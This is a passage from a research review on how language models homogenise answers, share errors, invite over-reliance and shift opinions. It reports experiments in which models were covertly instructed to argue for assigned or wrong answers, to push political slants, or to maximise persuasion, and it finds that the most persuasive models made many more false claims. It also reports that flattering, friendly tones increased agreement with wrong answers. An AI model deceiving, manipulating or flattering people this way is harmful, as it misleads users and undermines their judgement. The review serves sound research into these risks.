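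Asking the models for unusual answers mostly led them to agree on different ones. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. This fits the small gain in ideas that Schaeffer and colleagues got from rewording their prompts.

### Base models or post-training

Researchers have usually blamed post-training for the sameness. Peter and colleagues compared base models from eight open families with the assistants built from them. When asked for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 different wordings, the assistants named a narrower range of solutions than the base models. The odds that renewable energy came up were about 45 times higher for large assistants than for the smaller base models, a change that would take a topic from 10% of answers to 83%. The assistants mentioned alternative economic systems and social or political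 change less often. Results were similar for questions about poverty and homelessness, where the assistants mentioned a universal basic income more often and reforms affecting landlords less often.

Some of this may be harmless. The assistants wrote more concisely, which leaves less room for a second idea. An expert limited to one sentence might well choose renewable energy. Peter and colleagues reply that social changes are often quicker and cheaper than technical ones, so a reader who never hears of them gets a poor picture of the options.

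*Is Convergence Inevitable?* traces homogenisation to an earlier stage of training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) taught a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to follow instructions using about 1,000 examples. A few showed how to write metaphors, but none concerned the five test topics. The model still developed clear favourite images for most of the topics, such as a river for time. The researchers then added one example per topic. When the example used the model's favourite image, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. The model did not adopt an absurd image, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example, and began to use it only after the researchers repeated the example five to seven times.

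The researchers also got base models to converge without further training. Given only the start of a metaphor about time, Llama produced comparisons ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its metaphors were about rivers. With the same words in front, another base model, OLMo 3, compared time to a thief in 85% of its metaphors. These results cover metaphors on five topics, and the training experiments used one small model, so they are a narrow basis for a claim about pretraining in general.

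Parikh's results suggest that both sides are partly right. When given a handful of popular answers in each category, base models ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance, but they didn't generate it very often. In one family, OLMo 3.1 32B, the favourite made up 23% of the base model's answers and 54% after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers. The later stages, which use ratings and tests, made little difference. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

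Pretraining therefore seems to determine which answer a model gives most often, and post-training how consistently it gives that answer. "Serendipity" is a partial exception, because the OLMo base model never produced it in 199 attempts and it became the top answer only after the first stage of post-training. Developers have some control over the result. Of two DeepSeek models that descend from the same base, one gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 categories, and the other did so in 7.

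### How the variety of claims compares with a web search

One-word answers show how strongly models favour one option, but people mostly ask for explanations. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They put 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics to 27 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Software split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same. The researchers then calculated

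D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. The sum is the same entropy that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulation. Taking the exponential turns it into an effective number of claims. If a model makes ten claims equally often, D is 10. If one claim takes up 91% of its output and the other nine take 1% each, D is only about 1.6.

By this measure, up to 40 pages from a Google search contained more variety than the answers of any model. Search averaged 3,110, which is 18.7% more than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. The true gap is at least this large, because the samples covered the web less completely than they covered the models. Retrieval narrowed the gap, and it helped most on topics where the retrieved pages were varied.

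The comparison describes what a whole population could learn, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages or asks the same question in 200 ways. More variety isn't always better, because false claims count as much as true ones and a model can raise its score by confabulating. This might partly explain why small models scored higher than large ones, although Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat themselves.

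Most model families had become more varied with each release, and GPT-5 made one of the largest gains. In Parikh's census, however, newer models from several companies, including OpenAI, mostly give more conventional one-word answers than their older ones. Both findings can be true, because a model can answer "oak" every time it is asked to name a tree and still make a wider range of claims in an essay about trees.

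To check whose knowledge the claims reflected, Wright and colleagues also compared them with English and local-language Wikipedia articles on the same topics, for eight countries where English is not the main language of the local Wikipedia. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more in five of the countries and the local-language articles more in none. The requests were in English, so these results are weak evidence of what someone asking in, say, Japanese would read.

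### Effects on people's writing

This matters for human writing mainly if people use the suggestions they get. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, some short-story writers could see ideas from GPT-4. Their stories were better on average but also more alike. Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories to check whether the similarity was real. For writers who saw one AI idea, the published effect was 0.56 standard deviations, and three other embedding models gave effects between 0.29 and 0.50. A common statistical correction reversed the effect, but Liu and Shu traced the reversal to a flaw in the correction. The assisted stories were also 10% to 17% longer, and in the one check that allowed for length, the effect shrank to 0.21, which is weaker evidence.

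Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers and concluded that AI suggestions pushed their writing towards Western styles and removed cultural nuance. If everyone moves towards a Western style, Indian writers have to change their writing more than American writers do, so this convergence is also a harmful bias.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) offer a theory of how this could play out over time in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. They treat a writer's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often the writer uses a certain word or type of sentence. If everyone keeps using one assistant whose own style doesn't change, each writer ends up with

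final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.8, the difference between any two writers shrinks to a fifth of what it would have been. Assistants that adapt to each writer can preserve more of the difference. The model also shows why people might conform too much. A writer who sounds like everyone else gets the benefit of being easy to read, while the loss of a distinctive voice falls partly on readers. All of this is mathematics and simulation, though, and nobody has measured λ.

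Liu and Shu have so far not found this effect on the public forums they studied. After they corrected for length, Reddit comments in two political forums showed no abrupt shift towards uniformity between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2025. Answers on two technical sites in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, seemed to become much more alike after November 2022, but they had also become longer, and random answers of the same lengths showed an even larger jump in similarity. These results don't refute the experiments, because Liu and Shu could not tell who had used an assistant, and if only a few people had, the average would barely change.

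### When models share errors

People often check a doubtful answer by asking someone else. If three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they are always wrong together, that figure rises to 10%, and consulting the second and third sources makes people more confident in the answer without making it more reliable.

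Real models lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two of them:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

- p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates.
- ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 if they are independent and, when the error rates are equal, 1 if the models always err together.

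When two models each have a 10% error rate, the formula puts the chance that both are wrong at 1% + 9% × ρ. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.25 when pairs of models judged the same true and false statements, which would make that chance about 3.3%. If the two models agree on a yes-or-no question, their shared answer would be wrong 1.2% of the time with independent errors, but 3.8% of the time with a correlation of 0.25. Agreement would still make an error less likely than the 10% rate for a single model, but about three times as likely as it would be if the errors were independent.

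The 15 open models in the study made far more errors than that. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements, some as simple as the claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-two. For some pairs, up to 37% of the statements both accepted were false. This is partly because the test paired each true statement with a false one. Most people's questions would contain a much smaller share of falsehoods.

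Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' verdicts from their internal activity instead of their text. With one method, the correlation between models was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, that share was slightly higher across families. A second model that makes few errors is therefore a better check than one chosen only because it comes from a different developer.

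Multiple-choice tests can also show whether models make the same mistakes, because each question has several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more closely matched wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. So as models improve, checking one against another may be less likely to expose the mistakes that remain.

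Some of this agreement has innocent causes. A good multiple-choice question includes a wrong answer that would tempt people too. The official answer may also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions that all 37 models in a test failed. On one of them, every model picked the same wrong option out of nine, which could reflect a shared misconception or a mistake in the answer key.

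Models also made similar errors in tests of recall and forecasting. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about 300 writing systems and wrongly attributed features to them in very similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The forecasting result is weaker evidence of homogenisation than it appears, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in their training data.

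Correlation limits what a crowd of models can add. For n forecasters with the same correlation ρ between their errors, the number of independent forecasters they are worth is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. Together, the ten copies answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than the 70.2% that one copy got alone. Groups of different models are a little more independent. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading models, acting as judges, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

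Human sources aren't independent either, since many newspapers print the same agency report. But readers can often see the agency's name and discount the repetition, whereas two chatbots' answers don't show what the chatbots have in common.

Reliance on a few similar models can also shut people out. All five models that Chen and colleagues tested left out many of the same restaurants, which a less similar model might otherwise have mentioned. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and careful recruiters would have rejected them too. The harm falls on suitable applicants whom the models underrate for the same reason,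 because applying to another firm no longer gives them a fresh chance.

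## Whether people notice and correct false answers

A false answer does little damage if the person who asked notices the error. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer from a model, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. In research on AI-assisted writing, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also counts doubting an error-free text as under-reliance.

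A study has to measure both how often people reject wrong answers and how often they accept correct ones, because anything that makes people more suspicious will reduce over-reliance, even if it also makes them reject correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, found a shift toward trust. With a richer presentation of the advice, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). If overriding wrong advice counts as a right decision, their overall accuracy rose from about 62% to 67%, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad. With an assistant that was right less than 47% of the time, the same shift would have made them less accurate.

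In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The 16-point gap shows how well they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The two rates would have been equal if they could not tell them apart at all.

### Learning from an assistant's record

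*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four preregistered experiments whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps getting things wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

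In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

Participants learned the right answer after each conversation in the first experiment but got no feedback in the second. Both experiments ended on a question the participant had been unsure about. The third randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, and ended on the question each person had answered correctly and with the most confidence, so the assistant's last advice was always false.

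| Share who switched to the assistant's answer | Earlier advice always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confidently right, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confidently right, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, whether the assistant had been wrong or right four times in a row made no statistically significant difference to how many people it persuaded (48% versus 38%).

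Feedback taught people to resist the unreliable assistant, but it also led more people with the reliable assistant to give up a correct answer for a false one (67%, compared with 38% without feedback). Something similar could happen with real products, which are right most of the time. A user who checks a few answers and finds them correct has a good reason to trust the next one, and is then less likely to notice if it is wrong.

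Participants were somewhat better at judging the assistant's reliability than at deciding when to follow it. In the second experiment, they correctly reported that the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, but they followed both equally. In the first, people who had used the always-wrong assistant rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer.

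Confidence in their own answers gave people some protection against false ones. Across the four experiments, false answers were about 17 percentage points less persuasive than true ones to people who had been 90% sure of their own answer. For people who had been 50% sure, the difference was about one point. But 45% of the answers that people gave to these questions with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who described themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade.

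The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. After the conversation, people chose the answer their adviser had argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was human. A record of correct advice also helped GPT-5 more than it helped humans. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if its earlier advice had all been right and 55% if half had been wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45% in the same cases.

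The humans were a weak baseline, though, so the result does not show that people trust a chatbot more than a doctor or a well-informed friend. They were other participants with no special knowledge, and in 48% of conversations they had to argue against the answer they had originally chosen. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model.

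The experiments probably exaggerate how easily people give way to a false answer. Jones and colleagues chose difficult questions, and the undergraduates in the first three experiments initially got about half of them right, no better than guessing. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy and were not allowed to look anything up. Unlike the models in the experiments, ordinary assistants aren't told to win an argument for an assigned answer, although a model that has made a mistake may still defend it fluently. The questions also had objectively right answers, so the results may not apply to matters of opinion.

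### When people can check

People often accept wrong answers even when they can check the evidence themselves. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 917 people answered questions about videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. They could watch as much of the videos as they liked, and some also had an AI assistant with access to the same videos.

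Among people who had not watched the relevant part of a video, those with a helpful assistant were 27 to 35 percentage points more accurate than those without one. Among people who had watched it, the gain was 3 to 7 points.

In the last of three rounds, some participants' assistants began to give plausible false answers without warning. Accuracy fell to about 20% among those who had not watched the relevant part, 29 to 32 points below people who also skipped it but had no assistant. Among those who had watched it, the loss was only 5 to 9 points. This comparison may overstate the benefit of watching, because people chose whether to watch, and careful people may have been more likely to.

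Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. A few people seemed suspicious. The share of answers for which someone asked the assistant and then checked the video rose from 7.9% with the helpful assistant to 15.7% with the deceptive one for short videos, and from 9.9% to 13.8% for long ones. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the false answers came after a run of good ones, when people have the most reason to be trusting.

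Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer that was right half the time. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

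Yazan and colleagues found that people's general trust in chatbots best predicted how often they checked other sources. People with more trust checked less often, and they did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, which helped them when it was wrong and hurt them when it was right. The experiment therefore showed both over-reliance and under-reliance.

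Checking other sources also had limited benefit. People who consulted another AI source were more accurate overall, but those who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were not. This comparison favours AI because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the wrong options from misleading search results. The advantage of a second AI source came from cases where the chatbot was already right. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of checking significantly improved accuracy, as one would expect if the second AI often made the same mistake.

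The chatbot took a friendlier tone with half of the participants, using emojis and an opening like "Amazing question!", and their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of the other participants. The effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so friendliness probably makes people more likely to agree in general rather than worse at spotting errors.

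Some people doubt a false answer but accept it anyway. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who accepted more errors tended to start without reading the task carefully, paste in whole passages and keep going back to the chatbot's answer. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked a follow-up question, but then used the statement. The researchers set time limits that made the chatbot necessary, so haste may partly explain these results.

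### What helps people catch errors

Some features that developers add to help people judge an answer make people more trusting without making them more accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments on such features. Most of the experiments measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people had doubted or checked it first, so it is often unclear why a feature worked or failed.

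In some experiments, source links have made people less likely to accept wrong answers. In a large preregistered study by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. But Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Aral (2025) in which links raised trust in AI search even when the links were wrong or invented. Links may help people who open them and reassure those who don't, which would explain both results. Other studies have found that people often don't open them.

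One way to address this is to show the relevant passages next to the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. To check each answer, one group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched it, and a third had only an explanation from a second AI. The first two rows of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

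| | Full article | Three passages | Second AI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, and the main result was how people's errors differed. People with the second AI's explanation accepted nearly all answers, including more than half of the wrong ones, and they trusted the original AI more. People with the three passages caught at least as many errors as those with the full article and worked faster, but they also rejected correct answers more often. The full article helped more with answers that drew on several parts of the text, which three paragraphs may not cover.

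This experiment tested a second opinion under unfavorable conditions. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they asked that AI to justify the answer it was given. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong, but an AI told to look for errors would presumably have done so more often. The experiment shows the danger of a second opinion that mostly agrees, which could happen in practice because models share so many errors.

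Expressions of uncertainty can help people judge answers if they match how often the model is right. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that first-person hedges lower trust and raise accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the model's actual confidence. Confident wording misleads people when the model is wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculated this risk by multiplying how often people relied on confidently worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. The risk was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, so wording that suits one language may mislead in another.

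Numbers and labels are also hard to interpret. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so users didn't need to.

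The researchers then showed 5,151 people right or wrong answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various labels for confidence or sources. The labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions, so it cannot show whether a label would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong answer.

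Highlighting doubtful words in an answer reduces over-reliance but often has drawbacks. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which it also made people reject more correct answers. In a 2025 experiment with 400 people, Bo and colleagues tested three interventions: highlighting, a standing disclaimer, and answers that left readers to work out the conclusion. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but none generally made people better at deciding when to rely on the model. In some settings, people became more confident after deciding badly.

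General warnings have the weakest record. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) found that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Jones and colleagues told participants in their first experiment that the adviser might be wrong and asked them to think critically, but most still switched to its answer. A warning that applies equally to every answer does not help people decide which one to doubt. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues (2023), however, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the system tended to fail.

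### What happens in ordinary use

People might be better at catching false answers outside the laboratory, because they choose their own questions, sometimes know the subject, can search for as long as they like and may have a lot to lose from a mistake. They might also be worse at it, because they mostly ask about things they don't know, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the answer was right. Yazan and colleagues put a search button under every question and paid for right answers, but 63 of their 199 participants opened no ordinary web page.

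In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that most said they checked answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. But people may overstate how often they check because it sounds responsible, and those who check only sometimes could still miss most errors.

Conversation logs record what people do, so researchers don't have to rely on people's memory. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 368,644 exchanges in which someone replied to a chatbot's claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the person asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in some conversations, which fits the split between habitual checkers and non-checkers that Yazan and colleagues found.

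The 28.7% may understate how often people check, because the logs don't record whether someone opened a source or searched elsewhere, so a person who checked silently and moved on counts as accepting the answer. It may also overstate checking, because the study left out answers that got no reply, and satisfied people often leave without replying. The conversations came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to have them recorded, and they may not be typical users. A language model sorted the replies, though a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of those it labelled as checking or challenging. The logs also don't show which answers were wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of over-reliance.

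Many answers also gave people little help in checking them. About 32% used phrases that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Exported conversations may have lost some links, and some of the conversations date from 2023, when chatbots searched the web less often. People who respond to such an answer by asking "Are you sure?" are relying on the same system that may have made the mistake to check it.

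A much smaller study, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), did check by hand whether the answers were right. Most of the 50 conversations checked concerned recommendations, feelings or general questions about politics and morals. Only 12 answers made factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. Users did not always notice the errors, and in two cases they preferred the response with the most mistakes. One user showed under-reliance by dismissing correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. Twelve answers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show both over-reliance and under-reliance outside a test of reliance.

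Blanchard and colleagues point out that field studies of how people handle real errors are rare. One of the more realistic experiments they cover is a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which 1,298 people tried to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. Some used a chatbot, in which the researchers had planted no errors, and a comparison group used whatever resources they normally would. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group. Much of the accuracy was lost in the conversation, either because people left out details the model needed or because they did not pick out the right answer from what it told them. The errors the models made when tested alone were too few to account for most of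 the gap.

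## Whether biased answers change what people think

The harm a slanted answer does depends largely on whether it changes people's opinions. Researchers have tested this with writing assistants that keep suggesting one side of an argument, slanted chatbots, and slanted summaries that people read in passing above their search results.

### Writing assistants that suggest one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw grey text continuing their sentences whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word or ignore. The text came from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either for or against social media.

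People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The assistants also affected answers to a survey later in the session. Of those with the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant caused a shift of 0.19.

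Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, and the assistant influenced even posts that people spent four to six minutes writing, so they weren't only accepting text to finish sooner. Few noticed the slant, with only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed saying its suggestions were unbalanced.

The experiment covered a single topic, and the researchers had not asked for people's opinions beforehand. Williams-Ceci and colleagues addressed both limitations in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, on issues such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. On a five-point scale, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than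 people who did not. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers had recorded the opinions of the second experiment's 1,097 participants weeks before it began, and the comparison group's opinions did not shift.

Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. The theory that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written can't fully explain this shift, because these people wrote every word themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers another explanation. With an assistant, writers spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time evaluating and developing the ones on the screen. Even an argument they reject may have taken the place of one they would otherwise have thought of.

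About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's notice about mistakes did not protect people, and general warnings have also worked poorly against factual errors. The disclaimer also warns about the wrong problem, since a one-sided argument may contain no mistakes.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That is true of a close election, but the experiments measured survey answers, not votes, and voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side.

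### Conversations with a slanted chatbot

Unlike a text suggestion, a chatbot can answer objections. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked to a version of GPT-3.5 that hidden instructions had made liberal, conservative or neutral. They first discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most used the chatbot like a search engine, and about four in five began by asking what the topic was. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot became more supportive than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot became less supportive.

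Participants then played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After getting the conservative chatbot's feedback, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. This is a large effect for conversations averaging five messages, but the city was imaginary, so participants had no stake in the outcome.

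Just over half of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and their views shifted about as much as those of people who did not. The sample was small for this comparison, so recognising the bias may still weaken its effect a little. The three versions of the chatbot used much the same persuasion techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one talked about a fairer society.

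*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to persuade people, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. In the average condition, people ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a comparison group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points.

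Talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

These figures don't show whether a person could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive than the experts. But the conversations were typed, which suits a system that can produce a paragraph of evidence in seconds, and debaters usually compete by speaking.

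### Why persuasive models were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested which persuasion strategies worked. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

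When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Many of the additional claims were false, and the share that an AI fact-checker rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The fact-checker's ratings closely tracked those of human professionals.

Most other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

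| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the replies that a second model predicted would persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

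The last row suggests that the false claims were a by-product of persuasion and not its cause, since adding more of them did not increase persuasion. But this is a weak test, because the instruction to invent information made the model only slightly less accurate. The rest of the data offers better support, since the number of false claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to how much evidence a model offered, whether or not it was true.

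Except in the last row, the researchers did not ask for falsehoods. A plausible explanation for the inaccurate claims is that a model asked for many facts soon runs out of those it knows well and starts guessing, as it does when asked for an obscure birthday. The guesses then serve as evidence for whichever side the model is arguing. In the average condition, a model made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, it made 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Someone could therefore come away with a new opinion and several false beliefs that seem to support it.

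The two versions of GPT-4o are the most relevant comparison for ordinary users, because both were commercial products and the difference between them came from OpenAI's own post-training. However, this is only one pair of versions. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive, so a developer may be able to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness.

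### Summaries read in passing

The political conversations with chatbots in those experiments lasted nine minutes on average. Few people have conversations like that, but many see AI summaries. Google's AI Overviews reach more than two billion people, according to Xu and colleagues. Their study measured how well the cited pages supported the Overviews, but it did not test whether readers believe the errors in them.

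In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results on its topic: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top of the page or in the middle.

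Compared with a group that saw no summary, the summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and the summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper also concludes that summaries changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. That conclusion rests mainly on the summaries of harms, which shifted both by about a third of a point. The summaries of benefits had no statistically significant effect on either.

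A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, but its position made no clear difference to intentions or policy support. The summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, who may also be the most likely to search for it.

Everything in the summaries was already on the page, so the shift came from what they selected and repeated. The experiment had no balanced summary and none labelled as written by a person, so it can't show whether AI contributed to the effect. A one-sided paragraph by a journalist might have shifted opinions just as much. Participants also couldn't open the results, had not chosen the topic, and answered immediately afterwards. Google's summaries are rarely designed to be so one-sided, and Xu and colleagues found that they appear much less often for politically sensitive searches.

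### Biases that remain without the AI

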